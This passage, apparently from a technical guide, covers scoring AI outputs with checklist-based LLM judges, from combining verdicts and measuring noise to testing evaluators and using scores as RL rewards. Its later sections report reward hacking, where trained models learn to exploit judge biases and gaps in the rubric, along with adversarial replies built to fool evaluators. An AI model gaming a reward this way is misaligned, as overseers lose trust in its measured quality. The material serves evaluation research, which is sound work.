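The lamp reply's only fault is the invented refund time. Another answer to the same customer sticks to the policy, but it doesn't say how to start the return, and it mentions an "RMA" without explaining the term. This second answer fails two of the six criteria, though neither fault is as serious as a promise the shop can't keep.

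### Rules for combining verdicts

In these formulas, vᵢ is 1 if the reply meets criterion i and 0 if it doesn't, wᵢ is the criterion's weight, and K is the number of criteria.

| Rule | Formula | Lamp reply | Jargon reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | S = Σvᵢ / K | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Set weights | S = Σwᵢvᵢ / Σwᵢ | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| Learned weights | S = b + Σwᵢvᵢ | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| All-must-pass | S = v₁ × v₂ × … × v_K | 0 | 0 |
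| Veto | S = (product of vᵢ over the serious criteria) × Σvᵢ / K | 0 | 0.67 |

The set weights are 4 for making no claims beyond the policy, 3 for the deadline, 2 for answering every part and 1 for each of the other three. For the learned weights, suppose staff ratings show that a faultless reply scores 1, and that a claim beyond the policy lowers the score by 0.5, a missing next step by 0.2 and an unexplained term by 0.1. The veto covers the deadline and claims beyond the policy.

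The lamp reply scores higher only when the questions have equal weights. Equal weighting treats an invented promise and an unexplained abbreviation as equally bad. Few shops would accept that, but it is a reasonable starting point when nobody has thought about the weights.

All-must-pass suits deciding whether to send a reply, since one false promise is reason enough to hold it back. But it can't rank flawed replies, and false rejections add up across the criteria. If each of the six criteria wrongly fails 10% of good replies, independently of the others, all-must-pass rejects 47% of good replies. With a veto on only two criteria, 19% of good replies get a zero, and mistakes on the other four criteria just lower the score. Allowing one "no" also prevents some false rejections, as the cloud-security experiment showed, but it lets through a reply with one serious fault.

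A veto can cap the score instead of setting it to zero. With a cap of 0.5, the lamp reply would score 0.50, below the jargon reply but above a reply that failed four criteria.

Between the average and all-must-pass lies the soft minimum, which *From Structure to Validity* (2026) uses when it compares ways of splitting a criterion into smaller ones. A common form is

S = −(1/β) ln[(1/K) Σ exp(−βvᵢ)]

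When β is close to 0, this is almost the average, and when β is large, it approaches the lowest verdict. With β at 5, the lamp reply scores 0.35 and the jargon reply 0.22. One failure removes most of the score, but the rule still separates flawed replies. The lamp reply again scores higher because the rule weights all criteria equally.

### Learning the weights from human ratings

A team that sets weights by hand is guessing how much each fault matters to the people who will use the scores. With a few hundred overall ratings, the team can estimate the weights instead.

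*RocketEval* (Wei et al., 2025) used small language models to grade responses against checklists, then reweighted the checklist items to fit human annotations. With the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 as judge, the scores correlated at 0.965 with human preferences, about as high as GPT-4o's, at less than a fiftieth of the cost. A correlation that high usually comes from ranking whole models, where errors on individual answers average out. CheckEval's judges reached a correlation of about 0.5 when they scored single summaries and replies.

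Hashemi, Eisner and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Rubric*, learned a more flexible rule. They asked GPT-3.5 eight detailed questions about each conversation with an IT support assistant, such as whether it cited good sources, and one about overall satisfaction. Most answers were grades from 1 to 4. A small neural network took the probability of every possible answer to all nine questions and predicted how satisfied a particular person would be. Its first layer is

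z₁ = σ((W₁ + W₁ᵃ)[1; x])

Here x is the list of probabilities, W₁ holds weights that apply to everyone, and W₁ᵃ adjusts them for person a. A second layer has the same form, and the last layer produces a probability for each grade. Because the network processes all the answers together, it can learn that one fault matters more when another is present, which a weighted sum can't express.

The researchers trained the network on 741 ratings of 250 simulated conversations and tested it on 223 real ones.

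| Prediction of a person's overall grade | Typical error (root mean square) | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| The same average grade every time | 0.82 | – |
| GPT-3.5's most likely overall grade | 1.19 | 0.11 |
| GPT-3.5's overall grade, adjusted for each person | 0.78 | 0.21 |
| All nine questions, combined by the network | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| The network, also given the person's own eight detailed answers | 0.29 | 0.72 |

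The detailed questions accounted for most of the improvement. Adjusting the overall grade for each person barely beat predicting the average every time, while adding the other eight questions nearly halved the error. Removing the personal weights raised the network's error to 0.60. Dropping the question about redundancy changed almost nothing, but dropping the one about whether citations were present cut the correlation to 0.08.

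The two columns are hard to reconcile. An error about half that of the constant prediction would imply a correlation of at least 0.85 if both figures covered the same pooled ratings. Hashemi and colleagues may have calculated the correlations within smaller groups, so it is safer to compare figures within a column than between columns. The last row shows that the same design predicts satisfaction much better when the detailed answers are right. A team in this position would therefore gain more from improving those answers than from refining the rule that turns them into a score.

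A current model would probably need less correction than GPT-3.5. Learned weights can also overfit a small sample, and they made most of CheckEval's judges slightly worse. The shop should keep them only if they beat equal weights on ratings it left out of the fitting.

### How often scores tie

With equal weights, K criteria give K + 1 possible scores, so the shop's six give seven. The set weights above allow 13, and all-must-pass allows two. Outputs rarely spread evenly over these levels. Suppose two replies each pass every criterion with probability p, independently. The chance that they get the same score is

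P(tie) = Σₖ [C(K, k) pᵏ(1 − p)ᴷ⁻ᵏ]²

where k runs from 0 to K and C(K, k) is the number of ways to choose k criteria out of K.

| Chance of passing each criterion | Perfect score, 6 criteria | Tie, 6 criteria | Perfect score, 20 criteria | Tie, 20 criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2% | 23% | 0% | 13% |
| 80% | 26% | 29% | 1% | 16% |
| 95% | 74% | 60% | 36% | 31% |

Easy criteria give most outputs similar, high scores because their verdicts hardly vary. If a share p of outputs passes a criterion, the variance of its verdict is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when half the outputs pass, 0.16 when 80% do and less than 0.05 when 95% do. Twenty criteria that nearly all outputs pass produce more tied scores than six somewhat harder ones.

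Criteria that pass and fail together also reduce the number of useful score levels. If all six criteria always had the same result and 80% of replies passed, every reply would score 0 or 1, and 68% of pairs would tie.

In the experiment by Gondara and colleagues, two random answers got the same score 50–58% of the time with an accept/reject verdict, 24–30% with a 1–5 grade and 10–14% with a 0–100 score. By this measure, if each criterion has an 80% pass rate, a checklist of six separates outputs about as finely as a 1–5 grade, and a checklist of twenty comes close to a 0–100 score. A low tie rate doesn't mean the differences are correct, though, since random numbers would hardly ever tie.

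### How wrong verdicts blur the score

Suppose the evaluator gets 10% of verdicts wrong, in both directions. The standard deviation of the resulting error in an equally weighted score is

SD = √[e(1 − e)/K × (1 + (K − 1)ρ)]

where e is the error rate and ρ is the correlation between errors on different criteria. A positive ρ means that an evaluator which is too lenient on one criterion tends to be too lenient on the others. With six criteria and independent errors, the standard deviation is √(0.09/6), or 0.12, not much less than the 0.17 that each criterion is worth.

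A difference of one criterion between two replies is therefore weak evidence that one is better. If one reply truly meets five criteria and another meets four, the better reply scores higher 64% of the time, they tie 26% of the time, and the worse reply scores higher 10% of the time. Errors also pull average scores towards the middle. A reply with a true score of S averages 0.1 + 0.8S, so a faultless reply averages 0.9.

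With six criteria, the score's standard deviation is 0.12 if errors are independent and 0.19 if they correlate at 0.3. Adding criteria doesn't help much in the correlated case. Using twenty would reduce the standard deviation only to 0.17, compared with 0.07 for independent errors.

When a judge model scores several qualities together, its scores can be far more correlated with each other than people's are. In *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024) had GPT-4 grade four qualities of a summary together. Its coherence and consistency grades had a correlation of 0.98, compared with 0.32 for human experts. GPT-4 is an older model, and yes/no verdicts might behave differently, but a list of scores can contain much less information than its length suggests.

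An average score over many replies is much steadier than the score of a single reply. If verdict errors are independent from reply to reply and shift each score with a standard deviation of 0.12, the error in the average over 400 replies has a standard deviation of only about 0.006. A team can therefore detect a small change in its assistant with a score too coarse to rank two replies, provided the evaluator's scoring tendencies stay the same.

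### The Spearman–Brown formula

How much a longer checklist helps depends on reliability, the correlation between scores from two equivalent checklists. If a checklist has reliability r, one that is n times as long has

rₙ = nr / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Psychologists developed this Spearman–Brown formula for tests. If the shop's six criteria had a reliability of 0.60, twenty of the same quality would have a reliability of (3.33 × 0.60)/(1 + 2.33 × 0.60), or 0.83. Another twenty would raise it only to 0.91.

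The formula assumes that each new criterion is as informative as the old ones and that its errors are independent. Near-duplicates and criteria that every reply passes violate this assumption, which may partly explain why CheckEval's long question lists were barely more accurate than its short ones.

### What a yes/no cut loses

Some criteria describe a condition that a reply either meets or doesn't, such as stating the 30-day limit. Others reduce a continuous quality to yes or no. For example, a slightly confusing reply and an extremely confusing one both get a "no" on "Is easy to follow".

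The classic calculation comes from Cohen (1983), in *The Cost of Dichotomization*. Suppose a quality follows a normal distribution and has a correlation r with some outcome, such as customer satisfaction. If we replace the quality with a yes or no, the correlation becomes

r × φ(c) / √[p(1 − p)]

where c is the cut-off, φ(c) is the height of the normal curve there, and p is the share of outputs that pass. For a cut at the median, the multiplier is 0.798. Squaring it gives 0.64, so the verdict keeps about 64% of the variance that the full measurement explained.

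In Cohen's example, with a true correlation of 0.30 and 80 cases, a study using the full measurement has a 78% chance of detecting the relationship. Splitting the measurement into two categories at the middle lowers the correlation to 0.24 and the chance of detection to about 57%. A cut far from the middle loses more, and when 95% of outputs pass, the yes/no verdict keeps only 22% of the variance that the full measurement explains.

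Several yes/no questions with different quality thresholds recover most of the detail lost by asking only one. The percentages below assume that quality is normally distributed, the verdicts are correct and the score is the number of "yes" answers.

| Yes/no criteria for one quality | Explained variance kept |
|---|---|
| One, passed by half of outputs | 64% |
| Two, dividing outputs into thirds | 79% |
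| Three, dividing outputs into quarters | 86% |
| Six, dividing outputs into seven equal groups | 92% |

Three criteria with the same cut-off would produce the same answer three times and still keep only 64%. Adding criteria helps when their cut-offs differ, so that one separates poor outputs from fair ones and another separates good from excellent. The FineWeb-Edu scale does this with five increasingly demanding conditions.

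To measure how fully a reply explains the deadline, the shop could ask whether it gives the 30-day limit, whether it says the period starts at delivery, and whether it works out the last date for this customer's order. It should divide the deadline's weight among the three criteria. Otherwise, a reply that doesn't mention the deadline would lose three times as much as before.

### How fine is a model's continuous score?

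Cohen's calculation compares a yes/no verdict with an exact measurement. A language model that returns 0.85 may not have measured anything that finely.

Stureborg and colleagues collected 64,000 scores from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on a scale from 1 to 100. The models mostly used 70 to 100, almost never used 1 to 60, and gave 90 and 95 far more often than neighbouring values such as 92. On ELITR-Bench, a 2024 test of meeting assistants, GPT-4 scored answers from 1 to 10. Compared with human scores, it reliably separated the answers into only three groups, which *Conversation-as-Data RAG* (Perez Tapia, Liu and Xue, 2026) describes as roughly 1–2, 3–5 and 6–10.

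Perez Tapia and colleagues therefore used a scale from 0 to 2 to compare three question-answering systems. Their model judge and a human rater agreed on the best system but disagreed on the order of the other two. Removing unused levels doesn't make a judge accurate, though with 32 questions and one human rater, this disagreement could easily be noise.

Newer models' scores also cluster on round numbers. Gondara and colleagues tested three 2026 judges on a 0–100 scale, and 75%, 96% and 99.6% of the judges' scores were multiples of five. The best answer was tied in 40–47% of prompts, compared with 60–66% on a 1–5 scale.

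*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), on Thai law examinations, reports an extreme case. Claude Haiku 4.5 could give half points, yet all 15 of its scores on essays that other graders also marked were either 3.5 or 7.5. Its written explanations were coherent legal analyses, so a reader could not have told from them that it was in effect grading pass or fail.

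*Same Judgment, Different Scores* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the scoring range changes a judgement. GPT-5-mini scored the same answers on 13 ranges, including 0 to 5, 0 to 1,000 and −3.7 to 8.9, and the researchers converted every score to a 0–100 scale. Compared with the 0–5 range, 14.2% of scores moved by more than 10 points and 5.7% by more than 20. Moves of more than 10 points were more common on tasks such as judging writing (19.9%, averaged over four tasks) than on tasks with checkable answers (11.8%).

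Unusual upper limits had the largest effect. On a scale from 6.0 to 7.0, 16% of scores moved by more than 10 points, compared with 81.5% on a scale from 6.2 to 7.2. This is probably because judges tend to give round numbers. If a judge gives an excellent answer a 7 on the 6.2–7.2 scale, the answer loses 20 points when the score is converted.

Two of the experiments used the same range, 0.74 to 1.48, but had average rates of 23% and 16%, so some of the movement must have another cause. Without a comparison with repeated runs on an unchanged scale, the study can't show how much comes from the numbers themselves. Still, differences of a few points between individual outputs are too small to trust.

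More levels can also make judges look less consistent than they are, because exact matches become rarer even if the judgements don't change. *PersistBench* (2026) reports that three judges gave exactly the same score to 40% of 30 samples on a 5-point scale but to only 6.7% on a 9-point scale. The spread between judges, adjusted for the length of the scale, changed much less, rising from 0.073 to 0.096.

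### Ceiling effects and BinEval

Continuous scores also bunch at the top. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, the average score on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, was 97.4 out of 100 with the 0–5 scale, so no answer could score more than 2.6 points above average.

*Ask, Don't Judge* (Cho, Chawla and colleagues, 2026) introduces BinEval, which tries to avoid this with yes/no questions. A model lists the requirements in a task prompt and turns each into questions. Another model call answers each question separately, and the score is the share of "yes" answers. The researchers report that BinEval's scores follow the distribution of human scores more closely than earlier judges' scores do, and better separate borderline outputs from clearly bad ones.

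According to NotesByLex's *Decomposing LLM Judge Scores Into Yes/No Questions*, BinEval with Claude had the best average Spearman correlation with human ratings on SummEval, at 0.563. It led on coherence, consistency and fluency, while G-Eval with GPT-4 led on relevance. The two methods used different models, so Claude may account for some of BinEval's lead. BinEval also beat G-Eval and UniEval when it used gpt-oss, a weaker open model.

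Matching the human distribution is a useful sign but doesn't prove that a judge can separate outputs, since the judge could give the right number of high, middling and low scores to the wrong summaries. The correlations are better evidence, and like CheckEval's, they are weak on relevance.

Yes/no scores can also bunch at the top or bottom of the scale if the questions are all too easy or all too hard. CheckEval's groundedness questions had this problem with poor replies.

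### Soft scores and probability-weighted grades

Soft scores can break many of the ties between checklists. If pᵢ is the evaluator's probability of "yes" on criterion i, the equally weighted score becomes

S = Σpᵢ / K

Suppose two replies pass all six criteria. The evaluator gives the first reply a probability of 0.95 on every criterion. It gives the second 0.95 on five criteria and 0.60 on "Claims nothing beyond the policy". Both replies score 1.00 on the yes/no verdicts alone, but their soft scores are 0.95 and 0.89.

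The gap in soft scores is helpful if lower probabilities go with worse replies, but misleading if the evaluator is unsure only because the customer's question was unusual. The shop can check this by having staff compare pairs of replies that tie on verdicts but differ on soft scores. It should also be careful about multiplying soft scores in place of the all-must-pass rule, since six probabilities of 0.9 multiply to 0.53.

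A soft score doesn't make up for having too few questions. UniEval asks only one question per quality, and NotesByLex reports that UniEval's fluency scores barely correlated with human ratings in the BinEval experiments.

The same idea works for graded scales. G-Eval multiplies each grade by its probability and adds the results, a method that *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation* (2026) also uses:

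S = Σ p(y) × y

If a judge gives probabilities of 0.1 to a 3, 0.6 to a 4 and 0.3 to a 5, the score is the average grade weighted by probability, 4.2. Another reply whose most likely grade is also 4 might score 3.8. But different sets of probabilities can give the same average. A score of 3.7 could come from a judge that splits its probability between 3 and 4, or between 1 and 5. *Mitigating Scoring Bias* therefore compares the whole set of probabilities with a target. For a true score of 3.7, the target is 0.3 on a 3 and 0.7 on a 4.

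In the test by Hashemi and colleagues, probability weighting cut the error of GPT-3.5's overall grade from 1.19 to 0.90, mostly by avoiding extreme guesses. A constant prediction would still have had a smaller error. Weighting made the grades finer, but the original grade contained little information to refine, and the correlation rose only from 0.11 to 0.14.

### Repeated runs and many raters

When a hosted model's probabilities aren't available, a team can run the judge several times with some randomness and average the scores. Stureborg and colleagues compared single scores with averages of ten on SummEval, using GPT-4 as the judge and Kendall's tau to measure agreement with human ratings.

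| Scale | One score | Average of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 0.339 | 0.397 |
| 1–10 | 0.428 | 0.389 |
| 1–100 | 0.383 | 0.379 |

Averaging helped only on the coarse scale, where it broke ties. One call on the 1–10 scale did better than ten averaged calls on the 1–5 scale. However, the researchers used more randomness for the averaged runs than for the single ones, which may have made each averaged run's individual scores worse.

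Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *BatchEval*, use an identity that explains when averaging works:

(s̄ − y)² = average of (sᵢ − y)² − variance of the sᵢ

Here y is the human score, sᵢ is the score from run i, and s̄ is the average score across runs. Averaging removes the variation between runs but not an error they share. For example, if the human score is 3, runs of 3, 4 and 5 have an average squared error of 1.67, of which 0.67 is variance. Their average is 4, which has a squared error of 1. Three runs of 4 have no variance, so averaging them leaves the squared error at 1.

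People differ from one another more than repeated runs of one model do, so a group of people can turn a single yes/no question into a fairly smooth score. Gretz, Friedman and colleagues (2019), in *A Large-scale Dataset for Argument Quality Ranking*, did this for 30,497 short arguments on 71 controversial topics. Ten people per argument said whether they would recommend that a friend use it as it stood in a speech. The researchers chose a yes/no question because each person would interpret a continuous scale differently. The score is the share of "yes" answers, with more weight for raters who usually agree with others:

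S = (sum of the reliabilities of raters who said yes) / (sum of the reliabilities of all raters)

A new group compared pairs of arguments. When this weighted score and a plain average gave different winners, the group preferred the argument with the higher weighted score in 59% of pairs.

The team also measured resolution directly. They sorted pairs of arguments by the gap between their scores and checked how often people preferred the higher-scoring one.

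| Gap between the two scores | Higher score was the better argument |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.25 | 66% |
| 0.25 to 0.50 | 74% |
| 0.50 to 0.75 | 90% |
| More than 0.75 | 100% |

Two outputs' scores had to differ by more than half the scale before their order was right nine times in ten, and fewer than 1% of pairs differed by more than 0.75. These figures exclude the 3–15% of pairs on which the new raters disagreed too much, so the true resolution is slightly worse. The shop could build the same table for its own evaluator from a few hundred pairs of replies.

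Ten raters were too few for precise scores because the question was so subjective. When Gretz and colleagues split the ten raters into two groups of five, the groups' scores had a correlation of 0.42. The Spearman–Brown formula then gives a reliability of (2 × 0.42)/1.42, or 0.59, for all ten raters. It gives about 0.13 for one rater, close to the average kappa of 0.12 between pairs of raters. A reliability of 0.80 would take about 28 people per argument. Twenty-eight language models would probably give a less reliable score than 28 people, because models share many of their errors.

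### Scoring in batches

A judge that sees one output at a time has to decide what deserves a 3 without seeing a better or worse example. BatchEval puts ten outputs in one prompt. The judge comments on all of them, then scores each one, with decimals allowed. BatchEval repeats this five times, mixing good and bad outputs in each new batch, and averages each output's five scores.

BatchEval's scores on Topical-Chat, using a 2023 version of GPT-4, had an average Spearman correlation of 0.76 with human ratings. A judge that analysed each reply separately and averaged 20 runs reached 0.70 and cost about 30% more. Allowing decimal scores instead of whole numbers raised the correlation by only 0.01. The mix of outputs had a much larger effect, and the correlation fell to 0.66 when Yuan and colleagues grouped outputs of similar quality. A judge that sees ten good replies together may spread them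 over the scale as though some were bad.

Scoring in batches works better for ranking a fixed set of outputs than for live monitoring, where a reply's score would depend on which other replies arrived that day. The shop could reduce this problem by including the same few reference replies, from poor to excellent, in every batch.

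## Testing the evaluator and using it as a training reward

The shop needs to test its evaluator before anyone acts on the scores, especially if the scores will train another model. A wrong verdict during monitoring wastes a little staff time or hides one bad reply, but an assistant trained on the scores can learn to produce whatever the evaluator wrongly rewards.

### A test plan

The tests below start with basic checks, because there is little point in testing the evaluator on new kinds of output if it misjudges familiar ones.

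| Test | Sign of a problem | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out prompts: score replies to questions that nobody used for training or rubric writing | Accuracy is much lower than on the training questions | Add more varied questions, and look for cues that the evaluator has memorised |
| Each criterion: compare verdicts with human labels | One criterion has many false fails or missed flaws | Rewrite it if people also disagree about it; otherwise add labelled examples |
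| Combined score: compare totals with people's choices between replies | The verdicts are right but the ranking is wrong | Change the weights, add a veto or look for a missing criterion |
| Repeat runs: score the same replies several times | Verdicts change | Clarify the criterion, or take a majority of several runs |
| Reworded criteria: ask the same thing in other words | More verdicts change than between repeat runs | Train on several wordings, or keep one wording and retest after every edit |
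| Second judge family: score the replies with another company's model | Disagreements cluster on one criterion | Have people settle those cases, then correct the rubric or the labels |
| New kinds of output: try another assistant, another language and deliberate tricks | Bad replies pass | Label some of these replies and retrain |

The shop should split its data by question, not by record. Otherwise, a reply's six records could be divided between the training and test sets, and the evaluator would be tested on a reply it was trained on. The team also has to leave the final test set unused while it chooses wording, weights and cut-offs.

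Repeat runs give the baseline for the rewording test. Suppose 4% of verdicts change between identical runs, and 6% change when "Claims nothing beyond the policy" becomes "Every claim in the reply appears in the policy". The new wording then adds only about two percentage points. A small evaluator that doesn't sample its answers will normally give the same verdicts on repeat runs, so the team learns more about it from the rewording test.

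People should also check some of the verdicts on which the second judge agrees, since models share many of their mistakes.

Testing an evaluator on ordinary replies also reveals little about how well it judges unusual ones. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, tested an evaluator that judged 95.0% of criteria correctly on ordinary answers to questions about images. It wrongly gave credit 11.5% of the time when an answer reasoned at length but never reached a conclusion, and 18.0% of the time when an answer was designed to exploit its weaknesses. The shop could test its evaluator with a reply that recites the whole policy, or one that ends by claiming to meet every criterion.

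### False fails and missed flaws

Suppose staff collect 1,000 test replies, mostly from complaints, and 900 of them are flawed. The table compares two evaluators with a third that rejects every reply. It then shows how all three would do with the same error rates on 10,000 live replies, of which 2% are flawed.

| | Strict evaluator | Balanced evaluator | Rejects everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed test replies caught | 855 of 900 (95%) | 765 of 900 (85%) | 900 of 900 (100%) |
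| Good test replies passed | 50 of 100 (50%) | 95 of 100 (95%) | 0 of 100 (0%) |
| Accuracy on the test | 90.5% | 86.0% | 90.0% |
| Live replies flagged | 5,090 | 660 | 10,000 |
| Flags that are correct | 3.7% | 25.8% | 2.0% |

The strict evaluator has the highest test accuracy, but it rejects half of all good replies. On live traffic, staff would have to read 27 flagged replies to find one real problem, compared with about four for the balanced evaluator. Accuracy doesn't reflect this because only a tenth of the test replies were good.

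The two kinds of error also need different corrections. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compared possible evaluators with a panel of three stronger models. On medical criteria, Qwen3-30B-A3B disagreed with the panel on 38.1% of verdicts, and nearly all of these were passes that the panel rejected. A stricter cut-off might help such a judge. GPT-4o-mini's errors were more mixed, with 10.3% of its verdicts too lenient and 6.8% too harsh. Moving its cut-off would reduce one kind of error but increase the other.

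### An overall-score baseline

The shop should also check whether six verdicts work better than a baseline in which the same model gives one overall score. If the checklist takes six calls per reply, the baseline should average six overall scores, each from a separate call with some randomness. If the evaluator gives all six verdicts in one call, the baseline should get one call too. Both need the same policy text, and if the shop trains the evaluator, it should train the baseline on overall scores for the same replies.

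For ranking, the team can count how often each method picks the reply that staff prefer. Suppose that in 400 pairs, only the checklist is right on 38 and only the overall score is right on 22. The checklist leads by four percentage points, but two equally good methods would differ by at least that much about one time in twenty. For pass/fail decisions, the team can use separate data to set each method's cut-off so that it passes 95% of good replies, then compare how many flawed replies each method catches. If the overall score does better, the shop can rank replies with it and still use the checklist's verdicts to show staff what went wrong.

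### Rare failures and the MagicSchool evaluators

Precision is the share of flags that are correct:

precision = πc / (πc + (1 − π)f)

Here π is the share of outputs that are flawed, c is the share of flawed outputs that the evaluator catches, and f is the share of good outputs that it wrongly rejects. If one reply in 1,000 contradicts itself and the evaluator catches 95% of these but wrongly rejects 1% of the others, it produces about ten false alarms for each real problem. Its precision, the share of its flags that are correct, is 8.7%. For half the flags to be correct, f would have to fall below 0.1%. To show that f was that low, the shop would need to run the evaluator on about 3,000 good replies without it wrongly rejecting any.

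*When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse et al., 2026) describes this problem at MagicSchool, whose AI products serve millions of teachers. The company monitors their output with evaluators that each check for one kind of failure, such as a factual error or excessive praise, and return a pass or fail with a written reason. Staff could not keep up with the flags. When a second model re-examined 140,000 flagged failures from six months of use, it did not confirm 94% of them. In another incident, a vendor upgraded a judge model, and the pass rate for factual accuracy fell from 97% to 11% in a day, although the product had not become worse.

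The team revised 21 evaluators in three ways:

- **Repeated judging.** An output fails only if every run of the same judge, up to five, fails it. The process stops at the first pass, so most outputs need little more than one call.
- **Softer rubrics.** Depending on the evaluator, the new wording requires an unambiguous violation, requires the fault to dominate the response, or tells the judge to consider the response as a whole instead of failing it for any one item on a list.
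- **A different judge model for each evaluator.** The team chose it together with the number of runs.

They tested the evaluators on 2,482 synthetic cases, which gave 52,122 verdicts in total.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Flags | 4,002 | 88 |
| Real failures among them | 24 | 43 |
| Precision | 0.6% | 48.9% |
| False alarms as a share of all verdicts | 7.6% | 0.09% |

There was fewer than one false alarm per 1,000 verdicts, but real failures were just as rare, so half of the remaining flags were wrong. Thirty of the 43 real failures were cut-off or malformed responses.

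The exact improvement is uncertain. Staff checked all 88 later flags by hand but used fixed rules for some of the earlier ones, and those rules may have missed real failures. The team also tuned the evaluators on the same cases it used to measure them, so precision could be lower on new cases. The evaluators did not simply become more lenient, since they flagged 43 real failures, up from 24. Nine of them received stricter wording for important failures.

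The experiment can't separate the effects of the three changes, but the rubrics probably mattered most. In an early trial with three evaluators, requiring three runs to agree cut the number of flags by about 40%. Five of the final evaluators use only one run, including the reading-level evaluator, whose flag rate fell from 11.28% to zero.

Requiring every run to fail also makes it easier to miss borderline problems. If one run catches a fault 80% of the time, five independent runs would all catch it only 33% of the time. To guard against this, Rohlfs and colleagues tested the revised evaluators on 570 synthetic cases of severe failure, and the evaluators caught all of them. The researchers deliberately left out borderline cases, so the test doesn't show how many of those the evaluators now miss. They accept this risk because separate safeguards handle live conversations.

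Five other evaluators, which checked whether a response followed its instructions, still flagged 2–21% of cases after the changes. Each had to check a long list of instructions that varied between conversations. The team plans to write a separate evaluator for each of the most important instructions.

### From verdicts to a reward

To train its assistant on the six verdicts, the shop would have the assistant write several replies to each question, score them, and adjust the assistant to make the better replies more likely. Most of the studies below use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares each reply's score rᵢ with the others in its group:

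Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

Aᵢ is called the advantage. Training makes replies with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If four replies meet 6, 5, 5 and 4 of the six criteria, their advantages are 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. If all four replies meet five criteria, every advantage is zero and the assistant learns nothing from the group, even if one reply is clearly better.

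Dividing by the standard deviation also magnifies small differences. If four replies meet every criterion but the evaluator wrongly fails one of them on a single criterion, their advantages are 0.58, 0.58, 0.58 and −1.73. The assistant learns from this mistake as strongly as from a real difference.

Ties can become more common as the model improves. *ConRub-Med* (2026) trained a model to answer medical questions and found identical scores in 2.80% of groups in the first pass through the data and 7.73% in the third. By the third pass, 85.2% of the ties were at the maximum score. Ties are much more common when an answer must pass every criterion to earn the reward. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) merged each medical rubric into one verdict of this kind, and about two-thirds of groups tied.

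A judge can break ties by comparing the tied answers directly. In *ConRub-Med*, this separated answers in only 90 of 847 tied groups, but average performance on general tasks still rose from 63.0 to 74.3. The medical average barely changed. The general-task gain is surprisingly large for 90 groups and needs to be replicated. Soft scores can also break ties.

### Rubrics as Rewards

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, tested several ways of turning a judge's opinion into a reward. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 20,000 medical questions and, separately, about 20,000 science questions. Stronger models used reference answers to write a rubric for each question, with 7.5 criteria on average. GPT-4o-mini then scored the trained model's answers in one of these ways:

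- **Separate criteria:** give a yes or no on each criterion, then take a weighted average.
- **Whole rubric, one score:** read all the criteria and give a single score from 1 to 10.
- **Plain score:** give a score from 1 to 10 without a rubric.

The single score based on the whole rubric gave the best results overall. It beat the plain score by up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, the multiple-choice science test. Scoring each criterion separately also improved on the untrained model but did slightly worse than the single rubric-based score.

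A further experiment trained models on 3,500 HealthBench questions and tested them on 1,000 others.

| Information given to the judge for its 1–10 score | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| No rubric or reference answer | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric written from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| A rubric written by people | 34.8% |

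Most of the gain therefore came from telling the judge what a good answer should contain. A reference answer alone provided about two-thirds of the gain. The experiments provide no evidence that separate verdicts improve the reward further. Gunjal and colleagues set the weights by hand, at 1.0 for an essential criterion and 0.3 for an optional one. These fixed weights may have made the reward worse, because a judge giving one score could weigh the criteria differently for each answer.

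The HealthBench results may overstate the improvement, because GPT-4o-mini scored the answers both during training and in the main test. A model that had learned to write answers GPT-4o-mini scores highly would do well in both, whether or not its answers were better. GPQA-Diamond has known answers, so the smaller gain there is better evidence that the model improved.

### Evaluator errors and gaps in the rubric

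Training on a judge's score can make a model better at satisfying the judge without making its answers better, which researchers call reward hacking. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a judge's score as the sum of three parts:

score = true quality + bias + noise

A model can learn to exploit an evaluator's bias because bias consistently favours certain kinds of answer, whereas noise does not. If the shop's evaluator tends to accept "refunds are usually quick" as consistent with the policy, the assistant will learn to write it.

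Mahmoud and colleagues separated evaluator errors from gaps in the rubric. They trained 7-billion-parameter Qwen models on medical and science questions, using either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the evaluator. To find evaluator errors, they had GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 apply the same rubrics to the same answers. Every 25 training steps, they measured how often all three of these models rejected the credit that the evaluator had just begun to give for a criterion.

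| New credits that the whole panel rejected | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini as evaluator | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B as evaluator | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With GPT-4o-mini, the reward kept rising after the panel's scores had levelled off. The medical model's HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With GPT-OSS-120B, the score kept most of its gain until the end of training.

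Both evaluators made the same kinds of mistake. In about a third of the mistakes, they passed an answer that met only part of a compound criterion. In another third, they gave credit for something the answer implied but did not state. In the rest, they accepted a related idea or merely the right topic. Splitting compound criteria, as the shop did when it wrote its rubric, should reduce the first kind.

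To find gaps in the rubric, the researchers had the panel compare answers from before and after training, with and without the rubric. For the medical model trained with GPT-OSS-120B, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it didn't. On a scale from 1 to 7, the trained model's answers scored 1.07 points higher than the original's for completeness, but 2.91 lower for conciseness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 0.85 lower for accuracy.

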